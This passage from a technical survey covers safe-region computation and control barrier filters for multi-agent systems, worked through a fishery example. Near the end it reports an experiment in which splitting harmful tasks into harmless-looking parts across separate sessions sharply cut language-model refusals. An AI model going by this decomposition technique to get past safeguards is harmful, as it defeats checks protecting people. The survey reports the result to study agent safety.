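Cavagnari, Marigonda and Quincampoix extend viability theory to multi-agent systems in *Compatibility of State Constraints and Dynamics for Multiagent Control Systems*. The state is a probability distribution $\mu$ that describes where the agents are, and the constraint set $K$ is a set of acceptable distributions. The velocities available to an agent depend on its position and on the whole distribution, and a central planner chooses among them. The paper measures the difference between two distributions by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the root-mean-square distance the agents would have to move to turn one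 into the other.

Let $d_K(\mu)$ be the distance from $\mu$ to the nearest acceptable distribution. The paper defines

$$V(\mu_0) = \inf \int_0^T d_K(\mu_t)\,dt,$$

where the infimum runs over everything the planner could do. If $V$ is zero for every starting point in $K$, the planner can keep the population in $K$, and the reverse also holds. The main theorem turns this into a Hamilton–Jacobi condition on $d_K$. It requires the sets of available velocities to be convex, closed and bounded, and to change at a limited rate as the agents move.

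The problem no longer depends on the number of agents, but a distribution is infinite-dimensional, so a computer has to approximate it. The theorem tests whether a given set is viable, but it doesn't produce the kernel or bound the error for a finite group. That error can easily cause an unsafe state to be classified as safe. If one agent in 10,000 runs short by one unit of savings, the distribution moves by only 0.01. The approach therefore suits a limit such as "at most 1% of agents may run short" better than the rule that nobody starves.

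### Learning the value function

All these shortcuts need special structure, but a neural network can represent the safety value function of a general nonlinear system. The current line of work starts with DeepReach. Its network takes a state and a time horizon and outputs an estimate of the value. Training picks random states and horizons, measures how far the network is from satisfying the Hamilton–Jacobi equation there, and adjusts the weights to reduce the gap. Training starts at a horizon of zero, where the value is the present margin, and gradually lengthens the horizon. The equation involves the slope of the value function, so Bansal and Tomlin used sine activation functions, which reproduce slopes better than the usual choices.

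The first test, now known as Air3D, has one aircraft chasing another, described by three relative coordinates. The network got 0.43% of the volume wrong after 16 hours of training. The second test described the same chase with six variables, three for each aircraft, and training took 17 hours. At 100 points per variable, a grid with six variables would need a million times as many cells as a grid with three. The three-vehicle problem, with nine variables, took 20 hours. Training time seems to depend more on how complicated the value function is than on how many variables describe it.

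Bansal and Tomlin don't expect DeepReach to overcome the curse of dimensionality in general, and they say its prediction errors make safety guarantees difficult. Training penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, so the computed boundary can fall on either side of the true one. Even a perfect result would cover only a finite horizon, one second in most of the DeepReach tests, so it would be an outer approximation of the infinite-horizon viability kernel.

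Training sometimes fails outright. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, tested DeepReach on a drone that moves only up and down between a floor and a ceiling. DeepReach learned a safe region far larger than the real one, and none of it passed a later check. To fix this, they simulate many control sequences from each sampled state and use the best result as an extra training label. With these labels, the region that passed the check covered 24.6% of the space, close to the true region's 26.2%. On a test system with 40 variables, the share of the space that passed rose from 38% to 97%.

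Uniform sampling rarely finds trajectories that only just avoid a violation, so *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) adds training examples from such trajectories. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) derives a discounted equation whose solution has the same sign as the original value, so reinforcement learning can learn the correct boundary.

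### Training that errs towards caution

The next method starts from the fact that a very inaccurate value function can still describe a safe region. Suppose a function $W$ satisfies

$$W(x) \le \min\Bigl\{\ell(x),\ \max_u W\bigl(f(x,u)\bigr)\Bigr\}$$

at every state where $W(x) \ge 0$, with $\ell$ the margin from the previous section. At each of these states the constraints hold now, and some action leads to another state where $W$ is non-negative. These states therefore form a controlled invariant set, and they all lie in the kernel. In the fishery, $W(S) = S - 70$ passes the test. It is 35 below the true value at every safe stock, and it still gives exactly the right region. $W(S) = S - 68$ is closer to the true value at every safe stock but fails, because a stock of 68 leads at best to 66.

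Mathematicians call a function that satisfies the continuous-time version of these inequalities a subsolution. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, published in November, train a network towards one. The first inequality holds by construction, because the network can only subtract from the present margin:

$$V_\theta(x,t) = \ell(x) - t \cdot \text{(a positive network output)}.$$

The second inequality is that

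$$r = \frac{\partial V_\theta}{\partial t} - \max_u \min_v \nabla V_\theta \cdot f(x,u,v)$$

should never be positive. Training can only push towards this, so ConDR aims for $r \le -\epsilon$, which leaves room for small errors. A network could satisfy both inequalities by labelling every state unsafe, and in one experiment it did. ConDR therefore adds a penalty unless at least one of the inequalities is nearly an equality at each point.

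Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution $V_\epsilon$ of the shifted problem satisfies

$$V - \epsilon t \le V_\epsilon \le V.$$

The exact solution never labels an unsafe state safe, and there is a known limit to how cautious it is. A network with $r \le -\epsilon$ everywhere also provably never labels an unsafe state safe when the model of the dynamics is slightly wrong, provided the error changes the second term of $r$ by at most $\epsilon$. These theorems don't cover the trained network, because it only approximates the exact solution. In four test systems with 3 to 13 variables, the trained network violated the inequalities at 1% to 3% of sampled points, compared with 25% to 52% for DeepReach.

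In the six-variable chase, ConDR labelled 0.06% of the unsafe states safe, compared with 1.23% for DeepReach, but it labelled more of the safe states unsafe (0.65% compared with 0.32%). Givens and colleagues used the networks to steer the evading aircraft, starting from states known to be safe. Against the stronger of two pursuers, the aircraft collided in 7.8% of runs with ConDR and 9.8% with DeepReach. A likely reason ConDR's collision rate is so much higher than its 0.06% labelling error is that the controller intervenes only at the boundary of the learned region, where the errors are concentrated. The controller also steers using the slope of the value function, which can be wrong even where the function's sign is right.

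*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) also learns subsolutions. It simplifies crowded scenes by replacing two round obstacles with one that covers both. This can only lower the value, so the resulting error is also conservative.

### Testing only the extreme actions

As agents are added, the number of joint actions grows as fast as the number of states. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) avoids searching most of these actions in systems where each control acts linearly on the next state and has fixed upper and lower limits. In continuous time, the best setting for each control in such a system is one of its limits. The method tries each control at both limits while holding the others fixed, and keeps the limit that gives the higher value.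 For fifty agents with one control each, this takes 100 trials, compared with $2^{50}$ to test every combination of limits. A second network learns to imitate the chosen actions.

To cover long horizons, the method divides time into windows and trains a separate network for each, from the last window back to the first. Before freezing each network, it runs the learned policy in simulation and corrects the network's values, penalizing errors more heavily where the network labelled a failing state safe.

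Feng and colleagues acknowledge that always choosing an extreme isn't optimal when agents act in steps. In the earlier cannery example, the four controlled agents had to bring the total catch to exactly 45, which usually requires catches between their limits. Restricting the controlled agents to extreme actions is safe because it can only shrink the region, but restricting their opponents in the same way can make the region too large.

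For a drone with 13 variables that must fly through a gate, the learned region covered 3.73% of the state space, and a region covering 3.65% passed a statistical check. Neither of the two rival methods produced a region that passed. The largest tests had 40 and 80 variables, but their task was to reach a target. Feng and colleagues knew the right answer in these tests because the system splits into simple parts, so the tests don't show that the method could handle 80 variables that all affect one another.

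### Learning the region from records

The methods described so far need a model or a simulator. Monotone Viability Learning, which Wang and Zhang published in November 2026, needs only records of a system's states, the action taken in each and the state that followed. It runs the deletion algorithm with a network in place of the grid. In each pass, a recorded step counts as a success if it broke no limit and ended in the region that survived the previous pass. The network learns how often the recorded behaviour succeeds from each state, and the method deletes states where the estimated rate is below a threshold $p_{\min}$, set to 10% in the experiments. It keeps a recorded state if the records contain a long enough safe run from there.

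Wang and Zhang prove that after $k$ passes the learned set lies inside the true $k$-step kernel under these conditions:

- the system meets the previous section's conditions for the deletion algorithm to converge;
- chance plays no part in the transitions;
- at every state that survived the previous pass, the network overestimates the success rate by less than $p_{\min}$.

If no action leads from a state to the surviving region, the true success rate there is zero. The estimate must then fall below the threshold, and the method deletes the state.

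The second condition matters because, when transitions are random, a reckless action that succeeds by luck one time in ten meets the 10% threshold. The third condition must hold at every state, including states with few records nearby, so a good average on test data doesn't establish it. The set lies inside the endless kernel only in the limit of infinitely many passes, and the main experiment stopped after 20 to 23.

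The records also limit how much of the kernel the method can recover. Suppose the fishing agents' total recorded catches are spread evenly between 35 and 65. At a stock just above 70, almost none of these catches is safe, so the method deletes states that a careful group could sustain. With perfect estimates and a 10% threshold, the learned region would start at 76, where one recorded catch in ten is at most 38 and leaves enough fish for the stock to return to 76. The method errs on the side of caution here, but this means logs from careless agents give a small region.

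For a car that steers round an obstacle, 200,000 recorded steps and 46 seconds of training gave the error rates in the table below. Wang and Zhang also tested the method on 17 robot-control and driving tasks, and it stayed within the benchmark's cost limit on all of them. But this limit allows some violations, and the average cost wasn't zero. When the policy's proposed action fails the learned safety test, the method picks whichever of ten candidates has the lowest predicted cost, even if it also fails.

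The papers use "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite senses, so the table states each error in words.

| Method and test | Variables | Unsafe states labelled safe | Safe states labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConDR, aircraft chase | 3 | 0.09% | 0.71% |
| ConDR, aircraft chase | 6 | 0.06% | 0.65% |
| Monotone Viability Learning, car | 3 | 0.42% | 0.62% |
| Gradient-free method, reaching a target | 40 | 2.32% | 0.03% |
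| Gradient-free method, reaching a target | 80 | 2.10% | 0.005% |

In the last two rows, "safe" means able to reach the target. Only ConDR's errors lean strongly towards caution, while the gradient-free method's lean towards labelling unsafe states safe. The percentages also depend on which states the test includes. In a test with two cars in a narrow passage, the gradient-free policy failed in 286 of 100,000 runs, but the paper reports a false-positive rate of 100%. Every start in that test was safe by design, so only the 286 failures counted as unsafe, and the network had labelled all 286 starts safe.

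### Checking a learned region

A low average error doesn't guarantee that a learned region is safe, because agents don't visit states at random. Suppose a learned region for the fishery starts at 69.9 fish instead of 70. It mislabels only about 0.3% of the unsafe stocks between 35 and 70. But agents that always take the largest catch the region allows will leave 34.95 fish and bring the stock to exactly 69.9, from which collapse is certain.

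The cheapest check is to sample states from the learned region and simulate the learned policy from each. If the region is fixed beforehand and all $N$ runs succeed, we can say with confidence $1 - \beta$ that at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the region fails, provided that

$$(1 - \epsilon)^N \le \beta.$$

For $\epsilon = 0.1\%$ and $\beta = 10^{-16}$, the values Feng and colleagues used in their 2025 paper, $N$ is about 36,800. The number of variables doesn't appear in the formula, so this kind of check works for 40 variables as well as for four.

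If some runs fail, the designer can shrink the region to the states with $V_\theta(x) > \delta$. The designer chooses the level $\delta$ using conformal prediction, a statistical method for bounding a model's errors, so that these states meet the target. No such level existed for the drone that DeepReach handled badly, so its verified region was empty.

The guarantee allows a fraction of the region to be unsafe. In a region of $10^{12}$ cells, an unsafe fraction of 0.1% is a billion cells, which may all lie along the boundary that the agents are heading toward. The check also covers only the simulated horizon and depends on the simulator's accuracy. Givens and colleagues apply a similar check to the inequalities themselves. They prove that if $r$ never exceeds $\delta$, raising the safety threshold by $\delta$ times the horizon removes every doomed state. The theorem requires this bound to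 hold on the whole space, but their 200,000 samples show with 99.9% confidence only that it holds on 99% of it.

Formal verification closes this gap by checking every state. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) fix one backup policy and use a solver to try to prove that every state the network labels safe meets the constraints and leads to another state labeled safe. Each of the network's units is either on or off, so the solver can search through the on–off patterns. If it finds a counterexample, training resumes with that state included. The method also looks for whole regions of violations during training, so that fewer remain for the solver to find.

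They verified networks with two layers of 32 units for systems with two to six variables. Training and verification took between two and 33 minutes on average. The verified region contained 97% of the states from which the backup policy kept the system safe for a two-variable pendulum, 70% for a six-variable robot arm and 45% for a pole balanced on a cart. A better policy might succeed from more states, so even a region containing 100% of these states might not be the whole kernel.

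The solver checks a neural approximation of the dynamics, and the safety guarantee depends on this approximation being exact wherever the backup policy might act. Clement and colleagues suggest adding a margin for its errors. A language-model agent has no comparably small model that a solver could check, so formal verification is not yet feasible for the systems where sampling is weakest.

### Which difficulties will remain

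Some of these limits come from current tools. Six variables and 64 units are not theoretical maximums, and faster solvers or better-chosen networks could raise both. Verifying a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network, but a designer can choose a network that is easy to check.

Other limits come from the problem itself. Given a list of all the states and moves of a safety game, a computer can find the winning region in time proportional to the list's length. But the rules are usually much shorter than the list. For example, a short program acting on 40 on–off variables describes about $10^{12}$ states. When the input is the program, deciding whether the controlled side can stay safe forever against an opponent is EXPTIME-complete, so no correct algorithm can solve every such game in time polynomial in the program's length. This result doesn't rest on any unproved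 assumption. If all the agents cooperate, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

These results concern the worst case and finding the exact answer, so a particular group of agents may still be easy to analyse. With a hundred cooperating agents, the fishery would have too many variables for any grid, but a linear program could still test a state. Inner approximations also remain possible, since they may omit the states that are hard to decide. Checking a proposed region is easier than finding the largest one. A single state from which a policy leaves the region refutes the claim that the policy stays inside it, and anybody can confirm this by computing one step.

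## Enforcing the region with control barrier functions

Once a designer has a safe region, something has to keep the agents inside it while they run. A *control barrier function* does this by turning the region into a limit on each action. It is a function $h$ of the state that is non-negative in the region and negative outside it, together with a rule about how fast $h$ may fall. A *safety filter* checks each proposed action against the rule and changes the action if it breaks it. (The fishery numbers again follow from Rehm's rules and are not in the paper.)

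### The barrier condition

Take a system that moves continuously, with velocity $f(x,u)$, and let $C$ be the set where $h(x) \ge 0$. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call $h$ a control barrier function if at every state

$$\max_{u \in U}\ \nabla h(x) \cdot f(x,u) \ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x)).$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which $h$ changes under the best available action. The designer chooses the function $\alpha$ on the right, which must be strictly increasing with $\alpha(0) = 0$ and sets how fast $h$ may fall. The usual choice is $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$ with $\gamma > 0$.

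On the boundary of $C$, $h$ is zero, so some action must stop it from falling. This resembles Nagumo's boundary condition, as *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out. Inside $C$, $h$ may fall, but more slowly as it approaches zero. If the agents always choose actions that meet the condition with $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, then

$$h(x_t) \ge h(x_0)\,e^{-\gamma t},$$

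and the right-hand side never reaches zero. The theorem that Ames and colleagues give also requires that the gradient of $h$ doesn't vanish on the boundary and that the chosen action doesn't change too abruptly from one state to the next.

Some earlier definitions required that $h$ never fall. This is stricter than safety requires, because it prevents the system from ever moving closer to the boundary, even from deep inside the region. *Viscosity CBFs* (Hirsch, Fernández Fisac and Herbert, 2025) argues that the main advantage of control barrier functions over Nagumo's theorem is that they limit how fast the system may approach the boundary.

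For the braking car from the section on small systems, the barrier function is $h = d - s^2/2b$, the distance the car would have left after braking as hard as possible. With $\gamma = 1$, the condition requires the car to brake at a rate of at least $b(1 - h/s)$. At 10 metres per second, with a maximum braking rate $b$ of 5 metres per second squared, the car doesn't need to brake 20 metres from the wall, but it must brake at half the maximum rate at 15 metres and at the full rate at 10 metres.

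Agents that act in rounds need a condition without derivatives. The corresponding one is that at every state in $C$, some available action satisfies

$$h(f(x,u)) \ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,h(x), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the largest fraction of the margin $h$ that the agents may use up in one round. After $t$ rounds, at least $(1-\alpha)^t h(x_0)$ is left, so $h$ never becomes negative. This condition must hold throughout $C$, whereas Nagumo's condition applies only on the boundary.

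In the fishery, let $h(S) = S - 70$. The agents leave $S - H$ fish, which double, so the condition is $2(S-H) - 70 \ge (1-\alpha)(S-70)$, or

$$H \ \le\ S - 35 - \frac{(1-\alpha)(S-70)}{2}.$$

The agents also need at least 35 fish. The limit is never below 35 when the stock is 70 or more, so $h$ is a valid barrier function for every $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, the limit is $S - 35$, and the permitted catches are exactly those in the regulation map. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the stock approach 70 more slowly. The table shows what happens if the agents start with a full lake and always take the largest catch allowed.

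| $\alpha$ | First catch | Stock in rounds 2, 3 and 4 | Total catch over 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 70, 70, 70 | 450 |
| 0.5 | 57.5 | 85, 77.5, 73.75 | 465 |
| 0.1 | 51.5 | 97, 94.3, 91.9 | 538 |

The stricter limits produce more fish in total, because the fish left in the lake double. All three totals are still below the 600 fish that the agents would get by taking 50 a round, which every setting in the table permits.

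The same method works when the designer doesn't control every agent. If one uncontrolled agent may take up to 10 fish, the barrier becomes $h(S) = S - 76$, and the condition must hold even when that agent takes all 10. With a full lake, the other four may take 52 fish in total when $\alpha = 1$, as found earlier, and 46 when $\alpha = 0.5$.

### Which part of the kernel a barrier covers

The safe set of a valid barrier function is controlled invariant, since every state in it has an action that keeps the system there. If the safe set also lies inside the constraint set, it lies inside the viability kernel, which is the largest controlled invariant subset of the constraint set.

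The safe set of a barrier function may be much smaller than the kernel. In the fishery, $h(S) = S - 80$ is also a valid barrier function, and so is $h(S) = S - 99$, whose safe set is only the stocks from 99 to 100. A smaller set leaves room to recover from mistakes. If an unexpected loss takes the stock down to 75, agents trying to stay above 80 can return there in one round by taking 35. Agents trying to stay above 70 have no such protection, because a stock of 69 can no longer be saved.

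A set larger than the kernel can't have a valid barrier function. Suppose a designer tries $h(S) = S - 50$. At a stock of 50, even the minimum catch of 35 leaves only 15 fish, which grow to 30, so no choice of $\alpha$ makes $h$ valid. A filter built on $h$ works normally while the stock is high, so the failure is easy to miss. With $\alpha = 1$, the filter would let the agents take 75 fish from a full lake. The stock would then be 50, and no safe action would be available.

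*Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions* (Clark, 2021) gives two separate conditions for a reviewer to check. At every state on the boundary of the safe set, some control must keep $h$ from falling, and the safe set must lie inside the constraint set. When the dynamics and $h$ are polynomials, both checks become sum-of-squares problems like those in the previous section. Clark assumes the controls are unbounded, so agents with limited actions need a stronger test.

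#### When the kernel gives a barrier function

In discrete time, the safety value function $V$ always gives a control barrier function, provided a best action exists. The best action leads to a state with value at least $V(x)$, so the barrier condition holds wherever $V$ is non-negative, even if $V$ is discontinuous. In the fishery, $V$ is $S - 35$ at every safe stock, and lowering $\alpha$ slows the approach to 70 less reliably than it does when the barrier function is $S - 70$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the barrier condition on $V$ still allows the agents to take 65 fish from a full lake.

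In continuous time, the barrier condition uses the gradient of $h$, so smoothness matters. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the infinite-horizon value function is differentiable, it is a valid barrier function whose safe set is the whole kernel. If the value function is not smooth, a different smooth function can sometimes serve as the barrier function. Ames and colleagues state that if a controller keeps the system in a closed and bounded set, any differentiable $h$ that defines the set and has a non-zero gradient on the set's boundary is a barrier function on that set.

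If $h$ is differentiable and its gradient doesn't vanish, the boundary of its safe set is smooth. Many viability kernels have boundaries with corners, so no such $h$ can represent them exactly. A designer can round off the corners, but this excludes some safe states.

Corners in a region's boundary matter even when there are few of them. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a region for a point with limited acceleration. The barrier condition fails only at isolated corners of the boundary, but the point inevitably leaves the region through them.

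Hirsch and colleagues allow corners by replacing the gradient of $h$ with a test on smooth functions. The gradient of any smooth function that touches $h$ from above must satisfy the barrier condition at the point of contact. The function $h(x) = 1 - |x|$ has a corner at zero, so it isn't an ordinary barrier function, but it passes this test for one system in the paper. Hirsch and colleagues prove that the functions that pass are exactly the continuous functions that guarantee both safety and a limited speed of approach to the boundary.

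### The safety filter

A barrier condition usually permits many actions, so the filter chooses the one closest to the agents' proposal $u_{\text{prop}}$:

$$\min_{u \in U(x)} \ \|u - u_{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the barrier condition.}$$

If the proposal meets the condition, the filter passes it unchanged. When each control acts linearly on the system and has simple limits, the problem is a *quadratic program*, which a computer can solve fast enough to run the filter at every step. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) still uses this form of the filter.

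Suppose the lake is full, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and each of the five agents proposes to take 14 fish. Their total of 70 is above the limit of 57.5, so the filter reduces each catch by 2.5, to 11.5. If one agent instead proposes 30 and the other four propose 10 each, the total is the same and the filter again reduces each catch by 2.5, leaving the first agent with 27.5 fish and the others with 7.5 each. The smallest change to the joint action can therefore be unfair, and a filter needs a further rule to divide the limit fairly among agents.

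The main alternative is to let the agents act freely until they are about to leave the region, then switch to a known safe policy. Control engineers call this least-restrictive control. In the fishery, a switch that triggers only when the stock reaches 70 is too late, because one catch can take a full lake past the threshold. A switch that checks the next round's stock in advance is safe, but abrupt. If the agents propose 66 fish from a full lake and the fallback is 7 each, the switch cuts the catch to 35, whereas a filter with $\alpha = 1$ cuts it only to 65.

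Choi and colleagues report in the 2021 paper that switching at the boundary often makes a continuous system jerk back and forth, and that errors in the computed gradient can misdirect the control. A barrier filter intervenes earlier and more gently, but it can still change where the system ends up. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies controllers that would bring the system to its target without a filter, and describes how filtering can create unwanted resting points or cycles.

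Safety can also conflict with the task. Ames and colleagues put both into one optimisation that allows only the task requirement to be violated, at a penalty. In their cruise-control example, the task is to keep a chosen speed and the barrier enforces a minimum time gap behind the car in front, so the car slows down when it can't do both.

All these filters need a model that predicts how an action will change $h$. For agents built on language models, some researchers define barriers on the hidden states, which requires a different kind of evidence.

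### Control barrier-value functions

The Hamilton–Jacobi method computes the kernel but gives a poor filter, and a barrier function gives a good filter but no general recipe for finding it. Choi and colleagues' 2021 paper combines the two in a *control barrier-value function*. For a system without disturbances, it is

$$B_\gamma(x,T) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{0 \le t \le T}\ e^{\gamma t}\,\ell(x_t),$$

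where $\ell$ is the margin from before. With $\gamma = 0$, this is the ordinary safety value function over a horizon $T$.

The factor $e^{\gamma t}$ is always positive, so it doesn't change a margin's sign, and $B_\gamma$ gives the same finite-horizon kernel for every $\gamma$. It does change which actions are optimal. If a margin shrinks no faster than $e^{-\gamma t}$, the product never falls below its starting value, so the agents can approach the boundary at that rate without penalty. By contrast, where the ordinary value function equals the present margin, its optimal policy never lets the margin shrink.

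The same argument as for the ordinary value function leads to the equation

$$\min\Bigl\{\ell - B_\gamma,\ \ \max_u \nabla B_\gamma \cdot f(x,u) - \frac{\partial B_\gamma}{\partial T} + \gamma B_\gamma\Bigr\} = 0.$$

The second term can't be negative, and this is the barrier condition with $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$. The filter has an action within the control limits wherever the gradient exists.

In the first test, a point had to reach a target while staying within limits on its position and velocity. It could accelerate at up to 0.5, and a disturbance could shift its velocity by up to 0.2. The point reached the target with $\gamma = 0.5$ but not with $\gamma = 0$ or $0.2$. In the second test, a car moving at constant speed steered around an obstacle. The filter based on $B_\gamma$ steered more smoothly than switching at the boundary did, and the car reached its goal in time. With a barrier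 for an unlimited horizon, the car stayed safe but never reached the goal.

The shorter horizon helped because the system had to stay safe for less time, so it is an advantage only if the task ends or something else takes over by the end of it. Extending the method to an unlimited horizon can also break it. Outside the kernel, a system that stays in failure has a negative margin multiplied by an ever larger factor, so the function can decrease without limit. Choi and colleagues warn in the 2023 paper that the function can also become discontinuous and that the equation may have several solutions.

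Their 2023 method avoids this by working forwards from a chosen set to find the states that the system can reach only by passing through that set. The resulting value function is bounded and continuous if $\gamma$ is large enough, and any smooth function that satisfies the corresponding inequalities is a valid barrier function. They train a neural network to approximate one.

### Refining a candidate barrier

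Engineers often have a rough barrier function from a simplified model, or one learned by a neural network. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Tonkens and Herbert, 2022) introduces refineCBF, a method that starts the Hamilton–Jacobi iteration from this candidate instead of from the constraint set.

The fishery shows why this works whether the candidate is too large or too small. As in the deletion algorithm, each pass moves a threshold of $c$ to $35 + c/2$. The faulty barrier $S - 50$ gives thresholds of 50, 60, 65 and 67.5, which approach the correct threshold of 70 from below. The cautious barrier $S - 80$ gives 80, 75, 72.5 and 71.25, which approach it from above. Only the thresholds in the second sequence are safe to use before the iteration converges.

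Tonkens and Herbert prove more generally that the region after any pass lies inside the union of the true kernel and the candidate's region, and that once the process converges, the region lies inside the kernel. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that the converged region fills the kernel, but it came close in their simulations.

They tested four systems. A cruise-control barrier that ignored friction was too cautious, since friction helps slow the car, and the refined version let the car hold its preferred speed for longer. For a drone that had to avoid the floor and ceiling, the hand-made barrier was too cautious in some situations and unsafe in others, and refinement fixed both problems. The method still uses a grid, so it is practical only up to about six variables.

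Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues (2023), in *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, save computation by updating only the cells near the boundary that might be wrong. When a cell's value falls, the method checks its neighbours next. In a cruise-control test, a barrier based on the distance to the unsafe states failed in 14 of 100 runs, and a second barrier, deliberately damaged near its boundary, failed in 51. After patching, neither failed in 100 runs, which rules out a failure rate above about 3% with 95% confidence. The patches needed less than 2% of the updates of a full refinement.

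The drone tests used learned barriers, with 1,000 runs for each entry below. Tonkens and colleagues filtered two controllers, one they trained together with the barrier and one standard design.

| Drone model and controller | Runs that failed with the learned barrier | After refining the whole grid | After patching the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 variables, trained controller | 66.1% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
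| 4 variables, standard controller | 52.7% | 2.4% | 4.2% |
| 6 variables, trained controller | 2.3% | 6.1% | 0.5% |
| 6 variables, standard controller | 57.3% | 16.2% | 0.7% |

The six-variable barrier looked good with the controller used in its training but failed in more than half of the runs with another. A designer who expects to replace agents should therefore test the filter with agents that weren't used in training, including some that try to break the limits. Refining the whole grid made one result worse. Tonkens and colleagues suspect the grid was too coarse, and their guarantee covers only the grid points.

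### When actions are limited

A barrier condition is often easy to satisfy when controls are unlimited, because a strong enough action can overcome any drift. Real agents have limited controls, so a barrier that ignores those limits can require an action the agent cannot take.

Suppose the designer of the braking car uses the distance to the wall as the barrier, so $h = d$. The brakes directly change only the speed $s$, so $h$ changes at rate $-s$ whatever the driver does at that moment. Ames and colleagues handle such cases by protecting a second quantity, $\dot h + p h$, for some positive number $p$. For the car, this means keeping the speed below $p$ times the distance.

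With unlimited brakes, this works for any $p$. With $p = 1$, a car that is 12 metres from the wall and travelling at 12 metres per second satisfies the rule, but it must brake at 12 metres per second squared to keep satisfying it. If its brakes can deliver only 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 14.4 metres to stop, so it hits the wall.

One way to account for the limits is to choose a backup policy that respects them, such as full braking, and let $h(x)$ be the smallest margin the system reaches when it follows that policy from $x$. Ames and colleagues give conditions under which this is a valid barrier function. The region depends on the policy. In the fishery, a backup policy of catching 7 fish each gives the full kernel, which is stocks of 70 or more, while catching 8 each gives only stocks of 80 or more. *SafeSpace* (2026) combines the regions of several backup policies under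 limited controls.

### Barriers that conflict

Two barrier functions may each be valid even though no single action satisfies both. This happened in the counterexample about splitting a system into parts, where one variable needed the control at $-1$ and the other at $1$.

For a case in the fishery, suppose that the catch goes into a cannery's cold store, and the cannery uses 45 fish a round. The store holds $R$ fish and must never run out. With $\alpha = 1$, the two barriers require

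$$H \le S - 35 \quad \text{(stock)}, \qquad H \ge 45 - R \quad \text{(store)}.$$

At every stock from 70 to 100, the agents can satisfy either condition on its own. Adding the two inequalities cancels $H$ and shows that the agents can satisfy both only if $S + R \ge 80$. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) gives the general test. Conditions that are linear in the controls conflict exactly when some combination of them, with non-negative weights, cancels the controls and leaves a negative number.

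The agents can pass this test now and still be certain to fail it later. If the stock is 85 and the store is empty, they can take 45 fish, which brings the stock to 80. They can take 45 again, which brings it to 70. The stock barrier then allows a catch of at most 35, but the store needs 45, so no catch satisfies both limits. With an empty store, the agents can meet both limits forever only if the stock is at least 90. A filter that checks compatibility one round ahead would not detect the conflict at 85, although it is already unavoidable.

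*SafeSpace* proves that a combined region is safe if the barriers are compatible at every state in it, which rules out this kind of trap, but checking every state is hard. *Feasibility of multiple robust control barrier functions for bounding box constraints* (2025) treats a simple system that must stay inside a box, with limited controls and disturbances, and notes that even there, several barriers don't in general guarantee a feasible action. Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, measure at each step how close the current constraints are to a conflict, predict that margin one step ahead, and use the prediction to choose what the system attempts next. This takes less computation than checking the whole region, but it doesn't certify the region in advance.

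Sometimes a filter can satisfy all the barriers only by changing the action abruptly. *Strong Invariance Using Control Barrier Functions* (Usevitch, Garg and Panagou, 2020) shows that, under certain conditions, a filter can keep a system with limited controls inside several sets at once, even if its actions jump from one state to the next. The result requires that, on each barrier's boundary, an action can push the system strictly inwards.

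Combining safe regions is much easier when the system only has to stay in one of them. The union of two controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant. Similarly, Hirsch and colleagues prove that taking the larger of two of their generalised barrier functions at each state gives another generalised barrier function. A designer can therefore extend a safe region one barrier at a time, but must check all the requirements together whenever a new one is added. In the cannery example, the designer could replace the separate stock and store limits with the single barrier $h(S) = S - 90$ and a minimum catch of 45, which would give the filter a safe action in every round.

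## Dividing a joint safety limit among agents

The barrier condition for the fishery limits the total catch, but each of the five agents decides only its own. With 80 fish in the lake, the regulation map allows them 45 between them. An agent that assumes the other four will take their minimum of 7 sees room for 17. If all five reason this way, they ask for 85 fish, which is more than the lake holds. (The fishery calculations in this section again use Rehm's rules and don't come from the paper.)

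### Safe separately, unsafe together

A catch of 17 is safe if the other four agents take 7 each, so a test that puts each agent alongside four such partners would pass all five. Testing in pairs also fails. If each pair assumes that the other three agents take 7 each, the pair may take 24, or 12 each. Every pair passes, but the five together take 60, and the stock falls to 40.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents that can't reach a forbidden capability separately may reach it together, because it requires something from each. The smallest example needs only three capabilities, and models that link capabilities in pairs can't represent it. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) cites experiments with language models that fit this pattern. In one, models refused 88% to 96% of harmful tasks when given the whole task,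 but only 5.5% to 16.6% when the experimenters split it into harmless-looking parts and used a separate session for each.

In the fishery, each agent's catch is ordinary, and the harm comes from the total. This is the more likely problem when people each send their own agent to a shared service. *Worse Together* (2026) gives computing clusters and code-merge queues as examples, and concludes that giving each user a separate agent can itself create coordination problems that affect safety.

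### What quotas cost

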